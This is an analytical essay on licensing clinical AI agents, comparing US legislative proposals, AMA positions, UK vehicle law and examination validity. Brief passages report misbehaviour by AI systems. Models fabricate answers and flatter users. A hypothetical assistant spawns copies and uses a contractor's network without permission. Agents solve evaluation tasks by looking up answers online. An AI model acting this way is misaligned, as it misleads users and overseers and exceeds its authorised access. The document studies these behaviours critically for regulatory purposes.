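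Bressman concedes much of the point. He writes that passing a board-style examination "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models can excel at test questions and still make things up, tell users what they want to hear, or answer unpredictably in real settings. The *Phase 1 Landscape Report* from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society finds that AI can match specialists on defined tasks, but that these results do not consistently hold up in real-world care. Bergman says hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good performance on their own patients.

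All this is a strong objection to licensing an agent on its examination results alone. It is a weaker objection to the proposals, which also require supervised work on real patients. Cases from the clinic where the agent will work are a better sample than examination questions, but they are still only a sample. The harder it is to predict an agent's behavior on one kind of case from its behavior on another, the more cases supervisors will need to review.

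### Applying the parts of a license to software

The fourth premise is the most practical, and the journal proposals support it by matching each part of a license with a software version. The table's account of the Bressman group's proposal comes from a Penn LDI summary, and its account of Bergman's comes from his interview.

| Part | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
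| Entry examination | "AI national board examinations" on defined competencies | A score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the USMLE, plus any relevant board examinations |
| Supervised practice | An AI "residency" at nationally accredited health systems | Supervised deployment in the clinic, with a set volume of patients |
| Scope | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervision | Defined work in one setting |
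| Local approval | Each health system's AI committee grants and withdraws privileges | Each health system validates the agent on its own patients |
| Recurrent checks | Updated benchmarks every year, with reports on clinical performance | Renewal every one or two years, with continued monitoring |
| Discipline | Probation, required patches, suspension or revocation, with a public database | States keep the job of enforcement |

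Both groups want a federal body in charge. Bressman's group would ideally create a digital licensing board, though the FDA could assess systems before they enter practice. Either way, developers wouldn't have to apply to fifty states. State medical boards could then handle discipline. Bergman's group wants Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department, funded by fees from developers.

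Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) discuss Bressman's proposal in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They call it a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility, but they think it leaves critical details open. They expect that some central regulation would remain necessary because someone would still have to assess, before deployment, what harm a particular model could do. They call responsibility for errors a "thorny question" and doubt whether anyone could set up bodies that know enough about medical AI to do what medical boards do for doctors.

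Bressman's group at least partly answers the question of responsibility. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk work or work under a restricted license, and liability would shift to the developer as the agent became more autonomous. The shortage of expertise seems more serious, because physicians on a board can use their own experience to judge another physician's decisions but have no comparable experience of how a model fails.

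Some parts of licensing also become more like product regulation when regulators apply them to software. An order to patch a model is more like a product recall than like disciplining a doctor. Rerunning benchmarks every year resembles the testing after sale that the FDA is considering for devices. So the fourth premise may well be true, but partly because much of this "license" is product regulation.

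That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The last three premises support a way of gathering evidence that the FDA could use without issuing a license to practice. Only the first premise gives a reason to choose professional licensing, and in American law it determines whether the states or the federal government may decide.

### When judgment is no longer scarce

Professional credentials certify scarce human judgment, and Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, questions whether they still make sense once judgment is plentiful. A model that drafts a list of possible diagnoses or certifies a compliance report produces what looks like competent judgment, at almost no cost for each additional case. Lovén therefore considers it out of date to say, as economists commonly do, that AI makes prediction cheap and leaves human judgment as the scarce resource.

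Lovén sees human licensing as already under strain. The law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe, even if a model produced most of the reasoning, and licensing offers no way to express what the physician's credential means in that case. The limited supply of licensed people also keeps prices high while the cost of producing the judgment falls steeply. Lovén suggests credentials for particular ways of working with AI, credentials that make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs, or certifying the workflow itself through audits. He cites aviation as a precedent, since a type rating is separate from the pilot's certificate.

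This is a strong objection to using licenses to limit the number of practitioners, because a developer can run as many copies of a licensed agent as it can pay for. It is a weaker objection to licensing as a test. Lovén says that AI produces *competent-looking* judgment, and that verification becomes scarce as a result. He fairly warns against "certification branding" and wants verification infrastructure instead, but a license based on careful testing would supply some of the verification he thinks is missing. His alternatives also seem compatible with Bergman's proposal, because licensing one model to do defined work in one clinic is already close to certifying a workflow.

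### The Cicero and ALEC bills

State legislators have started to see bills based on the first premise. The most developed comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) dates from January. Legislators introduced early versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac. The institute has since revised the bill and renamed it *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), releasing version 2.0 on August 17 and version 2.1 on September 25.

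Under the bill, a state would license companies as "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Providers", a new class of health care provider. Whether a company needs a license depends on what its software does and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that only supplies information never needs one, while software that diagnoses or treats without supervision always does. A new licensee starts with a two-year provisional license and moves to a full one if it performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

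The institute also argues that without a license there is no mechanism for reimbursing an AI service, so developers have to charge patients directly or sell their software to existing providers. The bill would require private insurers to recognize the new license. Access to reimbursement is probably the main thing a license would offer developers that device clearance doesn't, and it would give them a reason to accept supervision and reporting.

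The legal argument for licensing depends on treating the agent's work as medical practice. The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the Federation of State Medical Boards, quoted by LexBlog, says this makes regulating medical practice a state responsibility. The bill therefore describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device. But a state cannot exempt software from federal device law just by calling it a service. Bressman thinks the Utah program meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance, and a similar dispute could arise in any state that passed the bill.

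The bill also departs from ordinary licensing, which requires a doctor to prove her competence before she may practice. The bill penalizes unlicensed practice too, but it creates a presumption that AI services are authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk, and it requires a two-thirds vote of an advisory board for new restrictions on what licensees may do. The institute's stated reason is that oversight should protect public health, not the income of existing professions. Bihorac replies that the supermajority rule, the insurance mandates and a cap on some damages plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. Both concerns are reasonable, but the bill addresses only the institute's.

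The *Clinical AI Services Act*, posted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), nearly copies the August version of Cicero's bill. ALEC is an organization of state legislators and private-sector members that promotes model bills. Its text matches Cicero's almost word for word in the purpose, the definitions and the makeup of the advisory board, but omits the long introduction in which Cicero argues for the bill. The two bills are therefore one proposal with two routes into state legislatures, and they don't show that two groups reached the same conclusion independently. ALEC posted the text as a draft from one of its members. A draft becomes official ALEC policy only after a task force debates and votes on it and the legislators on ALEC's board approve it.

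### What the AMA means by "licensure"

The American Medical Association, the country's largest association of doctors, rejects the first premise but has adopted some of the vocabulary of licensing. On October 13, 2026, it published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. Its principle is that an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework includes four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

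A footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes defines the framework's term "licensure" as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a license to practice medicine. Such authorization is closer to a surgeon's hospital privileges than to her state license.

The AMA has opposed giving AI a general license throughout 2026. In March, it received *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". At the AMA's annual meeting, delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. In August, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported on another framework, in which the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society insist that doctors remain central to care. In November, the AMA published *Who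 can be licensed as a physician?* and answered "Not AI" in the full title.

The AMA's members would have to compete with licensed agents, so it has a self-interested reason to oppose licensing. Its position is also in tension with its other policies, which rule out autonomous decisions. Vaidya notes that agents can complete multi-step tasks without human oversight, and that a wrong decision could hurt a patient before a clinician can intervene. A framework that authorizes such an agent to perform a clinical function comes close to accepting autonomous decisions. The AMA could resolve this by requiring a doctor to approve every case, but then the agent would be of little use to a clinic without doctors.

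The choice between the AMA's approach and Cicero's matters most to patients when something goes wrong. Bihorac writes that a physician's license binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Cicero's license would instead bind a company, which a state can fine or bar from the market. Software would make the decision about the patient, and the physician named as the company's medical director would not automatically be professionally liable for that decision.

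## Who or what would hold the license

A state medical board examines, licenses and disciplines one person, but a license for an AI agent could attach to any of several people, organizations or pieces of software. When the prescription agent renews a patient's blood-pressure medicine, one company has supplied the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, and the clinic has written the instructions. The copy that handles the request may run for only a few minutes on a rented server, and the doctor who signed the contract may never see the patient.

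| License holder | What the license would vouch for | What could slip past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | The model did well in the examiner's tests | Bad instructions, missing records, faulty tools |
| The configuration | This model did this work well with these instructions, tools and data | Any later change, including one the clinic doesn't know about |
| Each running copy | This copy started from approved software and may do this work | Faults that every copy shares |
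| The developer | The company builds and tests software carefully | A careful company's bad product, and whatever customers change |
| The deployer | The clinic can supervise the agent and stop it | Faults inside a model the clinic cannot inspect |
| A named human | Someone qualified answers for the work | Errors in cases that person never sees |

### One model, two clinics

The two clinics' prescription agents differ only in that the first sends every patient over eighty to a doctor. Suppose the second clinic once had this rule too, but deleted it because the referrals filled its doctor's afternoons. If the license belongs to the weights, both agents are licensed, and the regulator has no reason to look at the deletion. A license for the first clinic's configuration would not cover the second clinic's.

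The drawback is paperwork. Five hundred clinics, each with its own instructions, would need five hundred licenses, mostly because of differences that don't matter, such as opening hours. One possible solution comes from the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which lets the government authorize a single vehicle or every vehicle of a type. The government must try to describe the type so that its safety assessment applies equally to any vehicle of that type. A regulator could define a type of prescription agent in the same way, by fixing the model and the rules for refusing and referring patients and letting the clinic change the rest.

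Someone would have to work out which instructions matter, and with language models this is hard to tell from reading the instructions. A clerk comparing two versions might not guess, for example, that Gemini would sometimes fail to give a usable answer to a bare request, as happened in the eye-screening tests by Hunt and colleagues.

### A model that a customer retrains

Suppose a hospital group retrains the licensed model on its own patient records. A license that identifies the model by brand name would still cover the retrained version, but one that identifies the exact weights would not. The regulator could identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, which changes if even one weight changes. Comparing hashes would show that the model had changed, but someone would still have to retest it to find out whether it had become worse.

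A developer's license is little help here, because the developer didn't do the retraining. The EU AI Act instead treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, which moves the provider's duties to that company (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). This makes sense for the retraining, since the hospital group knows best which records it used. But the group knows little about the original training, and Blycha and colleagues argue that owning the finished system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

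Many customers never hold the weights. Their agents send requests to the developer's servers, so the clinic cannot calculate a hash and has to rely on the developer to report changes. The August version of the Cicero Institute's bill would require a licensed company to keep an unalterable snapshot of every version of its software for two years, including the weights and instructions, so that the state could replay what happened to a particular patient. But the bill exempts components the company cannot access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. For an agent built on such a model, the state could recover the instructions but not the model.

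### Ten thousand copies

A clinic chain could start ten thousand copies of an agent in a morning. Examining each copy would mostly repeat the same test on the same weights. But copying changes the effect of a mistaken pass, and we can calculate by how much.

Suppose 1,000 clinicians each have a 1% chance of a particular blind spot, such as not knowing that a common antibiotic is dangerous with a common blood thinner. If their chances are independent, on average 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 of them have it. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance that more than 20 clinicians have the blind spot is less than 0.2%.

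If one model does the work of all 1,000 and has the same 1% chance of the blind spot, there is a 99% chance that no copy has it and a 1% chance that every copy does. The average number with the blind spot is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100, and in the worst case every patient who takes the blood thinner is at risk. When a clinician has the blind spot, there is a 99% chance that a second opinion will come from a clinician who doesn't, but a second copy of the model has the same blind spot as the first.

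Real clinicians are not independent, because they attend similar schools and read the same guidelines. If each of n clinicians has a chance p of having a blind spot, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the number who have it is √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)). With 1,000 clinicians, a correlation of only 0.05 raises it from 3 to 22. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as a model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can therefore behave differently, but a gap in what the model learned will usually affect both.

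This gives a regulator a reason to examine a widely copied model much more thoroughly than it examines any one doctor. The regulator can also afford to, because if it would spend $2,000 on examining each of 1,000 clinicians, it could spend $2 million on examining the model that replaces them.

Splitting the work equally among ten unrelated models would also help. The average would still be 10, but the standard deviation would fall to about 31. The chance that at least one model has the blind spot would rise to almost 10%, but the chance that all ten do would be negligible. The real benefit would be smaller, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Still, a licensing authority might want to cap any one model's share of a region's care, which no medical board has needed to consider for a doctor.

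Copying can also make mistakes easier to detect and correct. If ten scattered clinicians make the same mistake a few times a year, quite possibly nobody will connect the cases. If a thousand copies of an agent make it every week, the pattern is easier to notice, and the developer can correct all the copies at once. This only works if someone can tell that the mistakes came from the same software.

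### Identifiers, certificates and registries

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in agents from other companies. The connection improves, but three months later the FBI arrives because the agents have been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one can find the one that approved the route. It is also unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

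Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the AI itself. A license that certifies competence requires thin identity and a record of the agent's configuration. It requires thick identity only if the threat of losing the license is meant to change how the agent behaves.

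Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could own property and be sued, and its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. They expect the AI managers to guard the certificate because the managers need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to go out of business. That is a poor safeguard in medicine, since patients would suffer from the mistakes before the company closed.

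The tools for thin identity are more ordinary. Chan and colleagues describe three of them:

- Identity binding verifies a person or company and links it to an agent, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public.
- Certification makes claims about an agent that others can check, such as which tools it may use and how much autonomy it has. The issuer can also revoke them.
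- An agent ID identifies one instance and holds information about it, including its certificates.

When the clinic's server starts a copy of the prescription agent, a certificate issuer might check the clinic's identity and the hash of the configuration. The issuer would then sign a certificate, a small file that lists the license number, the clinic, the permitted tasks and an expiry time a few hours away. Only the issuer has the key needed to sign, but anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The copy would attach the certificate to each order it sends. The pharmacy's computer would check the signature and the expiry time, confirm that the license is still in force, and refuse the order if any check fails.

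The certificate is evidence of what the issuer checked when the copy started. Someone who controls the server might later put a different model behind a valid certificate, and even an accurate certificate doesn't show that the agent's answers are good. The pharmacy would also need to know whom to hold responsible. According to Blycha and colleagues, technical standards such as SPIFFE, which identifies running programs, and OAuth, which grants them access, can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

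Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would link every agent to a legal person from its creation. If an agent started other agents, each new agent would get a "child entry" under its parent, with permissions no wider than the parent's. The home assistant's seventeen copies would then appear as seventeen children of one parent, and an investigator could trace the bad route without deciding how many agents there "really" were. The registry would protect people only where pharmacies, banks and other services refused unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues accept that its benefit depends on how many agents are in it, and they list testing it in practice among their open questions.

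Existing registers are much simpler. The EU AI Act requires providers of the high-risk systems it lists to register themselves and each system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The database doesn't list individual running copies or track what they do.

### A banned model under a new name

A surgeon's revocation stays on record when the surgeon moves to another state, but a company can avoid one by renaming its software. Suppose a regulator bans a model that writes prescriptions, and a new company buys it and sells it under another name. A list of banned hashes would identify an exact copy but not one the new owner had retrained for an hour, because retraining would change the hash even if the model still made nearly all the same mistakes.

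Banning the old company wouldn't stop the new one. The Cicero bill requires criminal background checks on a licensed company's medical director, its official who answers to the state, and anyone who owns at least 10% of it, but a law-abiding buyer of banned software would pass these checks.

A better defense would make every applicant declare which model its product came from, and punish false answers. Under Britain's vehicle law, a company already commits a crime if it gives the government false information relevant to safety or withholds information it has to provide, and individuals can face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to fourteen years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A regulator could also test the new product on the cases that the banned model got wrong. If the new product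 made the same unusual mistakes, the regulator would have good grounds to ask where it came from.

### Licensing the company

From 2017 to 2022, the FDA tried approving developers in a pilot program called Pre-Cert. The program aimed to approve medical software based on how much regulators trusted its manufacturer (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*). FDA staff interviewed engineers, security experts and managers at the nine participating companies, and collected about 250 measures of company performance, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update.

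The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), found that a single appraisal of a company could inform the reviews of several of its products. The appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and those reviews were especially valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. When the FDA tried adding appraisals to past applications, reviewers could use either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed account, but a summary in between raised more questions than it answered.

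Pre-Cert was a weak test of company licensing in some ways. The FDA stopped at nine companies because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions. Few of the nine companies' products qualified for the pilot, and the FDA had not settled its criteria before the appraisals began. It concluded that the program was impractical without new legislation. But the finding about clinical performance doesn't depend on any of this, because a company can follow excellent procedures and still build software that misses a disease in patients unlike those it was tested on.

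The Cicero bill makes a company the license holder, but the configuration still matters because the company's software may do only work that fits the specifications, training data and intended use that the company submitted to the state. Each licensed company would get a single state provider number for billing the state's own health programs. All copies of its software would bill under that number, so a claim wouldn't show which copy, or even which version, had treated the patient.

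### A law firm that runs on software

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority has also licensed a company, but it made people accountable for the software. In 2025 it authorized Garfield.Law Ltd, the first firm it had approved to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Garfield began by helping businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software guides them through the small claims process up to trial.

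According to the SRA, the software takes a step only if the client approves it. It cannot suggest case law, because language models are especially likely to make things up there. Before approving the firm, the regulator asked how it would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. The head of the profession's association, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025), called the approval a significant milestone and stressed that solicitors remain accountable.

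This approach needed no new kind of license, and it can be repeated. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* also discusses a second AI-enabled firm, LawFairy. This approach suits a small service with a narrow job, but it would work less well for a much larger one. If ten thousand copies of an agent each finished twenty tasks a day, a solicitor who spent eight hours checking them at one minute per task would see about one in 400. Her name on the license would make her answerable for mistakes in all of them, including the great majority she had never checked. The client's approval is also a weak check if the client is a shopkeeper who has never been to court.

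Other law firms can offer Garfield's software under their own brands, so one fault could produce complaints against several firms. A regulator whose records listed only firms and solicitors might take a long time to notice that the complaints had a common source.

### Splitting the responsibility

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles combines several of the possible license holders. The government authorizes a vehicle or a type of vehicle for stated places and circumstances, which is close to licensing a configuration. Each authorization must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this company will usually be the manufacturer or developer. A public register lists the company responsible for each authorization.

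For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the law lets the government license an operator as well. The operator would have to detect and respond to problems during the journey. Both companies should be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do their part.

The government can also require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it gives regulators. If the company commits an offense by withholding safety information or giving false information, the nominated person is guilty too, unless she took all reasonable precautions to prevent the offense. Senior managers who consent to the offense are also guilty. The nominated person's duty is lighter than that of the named human in Garfield's arrangement, because one person can plausibly make sure that a company's safety reports are honest but can't check every turn that ten thousand vehicles make.

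The part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that creates these roles had not come into force by mid-June 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027. But the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the government was seeking views on the detailed rules for operators and planned a further consultation.

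The split would also be harder to apply in a clinic. A taxi company that runs self-driving cars normally doesn't need to rewrite their driving software, but clinics routinely write instructions for their agents. The clinic that deleted the rule about patients over eighty was acting partly as a developer. A medical version of the British scheme could make the developer responsible for the approved type and the clinic for running it, but a clinic that changed one of the fixed rules would have to take on the developer's duties for that change.

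## Entry examinations and what they show about an AI agent

Someone has to test the agent before it starts work, no matter who holds the license. Bergman and colleagues propose the median human score on the USMLE as the minimum. That requirement would probably exclude few serious developers, because language models already pass medical licensing examinations. What a regulator could learn from a pass depends on why examinations work for people.

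### Why a few hundred questions can be enough for a doctor

An examination is valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Validity therefore depends on how people use the scores, as Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) point out in *Passing is not entrusting*, an article on certifying intensive care doctors. For example, an anatomy test might be a good way to choose medical students but not surgeons.

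Nica and colleagues draw on Michael Kane, an American specialist in testing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, breaks the reasoning from a score to a decision into steps. For a surgeon, they run roughly as follows:

1. Scoring: the examiners marked her answers correctly.
2. Generalization: she would have scored about the same on another set of questions like these.
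3. Extrapolation: people who answer such questions well also treat patients well.
4. Decision: her level is high enough to let her practice.

Examination results can depend on who does the marking. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a clinical examination for British physicians, in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one result in 25 from a pass to a fail or the reverse. This problem may be easier to fix for AI agents, because any number of examiners can mark the same transcript.

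An examination uses a sample of questions to estimate how a candidate would do on all the questions an examiner might ask. If she could answer 80% of all those questions, her score on 300 chosen at random would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or about 2.3 percentage points. The same formula works for an AI agent, provided the questions are new to it.

Extrapolating from tested abilities to untested ones is the hard step, and it works for people because their abilities tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. A doctor who can explain on paper why a drug is dangerous in kidney failure has usually also learned to read a chart, notice that a patient is getting worse, and recognize a case that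 is beyond her abilities. Examiners can therefore leave most of these other skills untested.

There is decent evidence that the extrapolation holds for doctors. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly certified hospitalists (doctors who look after hospital inpatients) and about 455,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8% less likely to die within a week than those whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within a week, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during residency showed no significant link with these deaths.

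Norcini and colleagues (2014) found something similar in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, which covered 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. Patients whose doctors scored one standard deviation higher on the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE had a 4% lower risk of death. Both studies were observational and included only doctors who had passed, so they provide only indirect evidence about the people the examinations kept out.

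These effects are modest but worth having, and they probably don't come from the score itself. A student who memorized a stolen answer key would raise her score without making her patients any safer, because she would have the answers without the knowledge and habits that usually come with them. An AI developer can do something similar by accident.

### Nevada's road test for a car

In May 2012, Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles tested Google's self-driving Toyota Prius on the streets of Las Vegas, using an examination designed for people. It then issued the country's first license to test such a car on public roads.

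The journalist Mark Harris later obtained the records and described the drive in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* (2014). Google chose the route, which was about 14 miles long, and set limits on the road and weather conditions. The car passed, although Google's engineers had to take control twice, at least once because of roadworks.

A teenager would not normally pass a road test if she chose her own route and needed someone to grab the wheel. Nevada's leniency is easier to defend because the license covered only testing, with people aboard who could take over. But even a strict examiner would have learned less from this drive than from the same drive by a teenager. A road test rarely includes a ball rolling into the street or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The examiner can assume that a teenager knows a child may follow the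 ball, because she grew up around children. Nobody could assume that the Prius would account for this, so Nevada would have had to test for it separately.

### Hard cases and easy questions

AI systems now do very well on medical cases that most doctors find extremely hard. Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs a panel of AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the diagnosis and track the cost. The system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The results appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

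The physicians' score depended heavily on whether they could use reference materials. Park (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that physicians without them solved only 22% of the difficult cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported that an earlier version of the system was right more than four times as often as experienced physicians. When physicians can use textbooks and internet searches, the ratio is a little over two. A regulator that wants to set an agent's pass mark at the human median has to decide which humans to test and what they may look up.

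Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases like these, and that the comparison did not include them. Much of the system's improvement also came from stronger underlying models. Microsoft tried the panel with models from several companies, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 83% score therefore applies to one panel running on particular models, and it wouldn't apply to a hospital that ran the panel on a cheaper one. The score also measures how well the panel named diseases in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish how patients would fare.

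If abilities went together in AI as they do in people, a system this good at rare diseases would almost never fail at something easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that most people can answer, to test whether the best models fail at easy tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five strong models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and then added three close variants.

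Researchers tested 18 models on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants of each question. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

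These scores understate the models' reliability on randomly chosen easy questions, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that models had failed. The questions also have nothing to do with medicine. But the scores do show that a model can solve a problem, then fail on nearly the same problem a moment later. An ordinary examination would hardly detect this, because it asks each question once and adds up the marks. Repeating questions would be tedious for a surgeon, but software can get through the longer examination in an afternoon. A licensing examination for an agent could therefore ask every question several times in slightly different forms and give credit only if all the answers were right.

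Consistency matters more for an agent because it makes so many decisions. An agent that is right 97% of the time and handles 2,000 prescription renewals a day gets 60 wrong. Some of those errors may be more dangerous than others, so an examination should probably count a missed drug interaction differently from a misspelled pharmacy address.

### The patient's half of the conversation

An examination question arrives with the relevant facts already in it. A patient may leave out the one that matters, or mention it last.

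*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care, with options from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

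Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In the transcripts, users often gave incomplete descriptions, and models often mentioned the right condition among several others, after which the user picked a wrong one.

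The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so these percentages are not a reliable estimate for current chatbots, which may be much better at asking for missing details. The gap itself is the lasting finding, because an examiner who tested only the models would have missed it.

A similar gap can appear when professionals use a model. Nica and colleagues cite a randomized trial from 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did better than the physicians with or without it. But in a later trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians who used GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about managing patients. Both trials used models that are now old, but they suggest that the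 benefit depends on the task and on how doctors use the model, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

The obvious remedy is to include a patient in the examination. Medical schools do this with actors who learn a case and answer a student's questions in character. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) found that Canadian doctors who had communicated poorly with such actors later received more complaints. The USMLE also had a part with actors until the program dropped it in 2021.

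Developers would prefer to test an AI agent on patients simulated by a second language model, which costs almost nothing. Bean and colleagues tried this, and the simulated patients did not predict where real people would fail. A language model playing a patient tends to describe its symptoms clearly and take in the whole answer. So an agent that advises the public should have to pass an examination with ordinary people, including some who are old, worried or not fluent in the language. Recruiting a thousand of them would cost much more than a school examination, but much less than the studies that device makers often have to run.

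### Questions seen before the examination

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including medical textbooks, practice questions and published cases. If an examination question was in that text, a right answer may show only that the model has stored it. The question may have been included by accident, and the developer may not know it was there.

One way to check whether a model worked out its answers or remembered them is to change the questions. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A candidate who had worked out the answer should then choose the new option. The six models' accuracy fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points, and those that reasoned step by step before answering lost the least.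 People would probably find the altered questions harder too, so memory doesn't account for the whole drop. But a model whose accuracy falls by 38 points didn't reach its original score the way a doctor would have.

Agents can also look up answers during a test. In transcripts of its own evaluations on a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, the American standards agency NIST identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by using a solution from the internet, and one in which the older o3 did. Another test asks agents to repair old faults in public software, and the agent can sometimes find the repair in a newer version of the same code. Doctors may look things up at work, so an examiner shouldn't ban agents from doing so outright, but should distinguish this from looking up the examination's own answers.

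Keeping exam questions secret mostly prevents them from ending up in an agent's training data. The security company Gray Swan keeps its safety test questions private for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs. However, if an agent runs on its developer's servers, the examiner has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. A regulator would need to run the agent on a computer it controls, or retire every question after one sitting. It would also need outside experts to review the secret questions, since nobody else could spot a bad one.

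### Passing on the twentieth attempt

A doctor who fails part of the USMLE has to study again and gets only four attempts at each part, while an AI developer can change a few instructions and resubmit the agent the same day.

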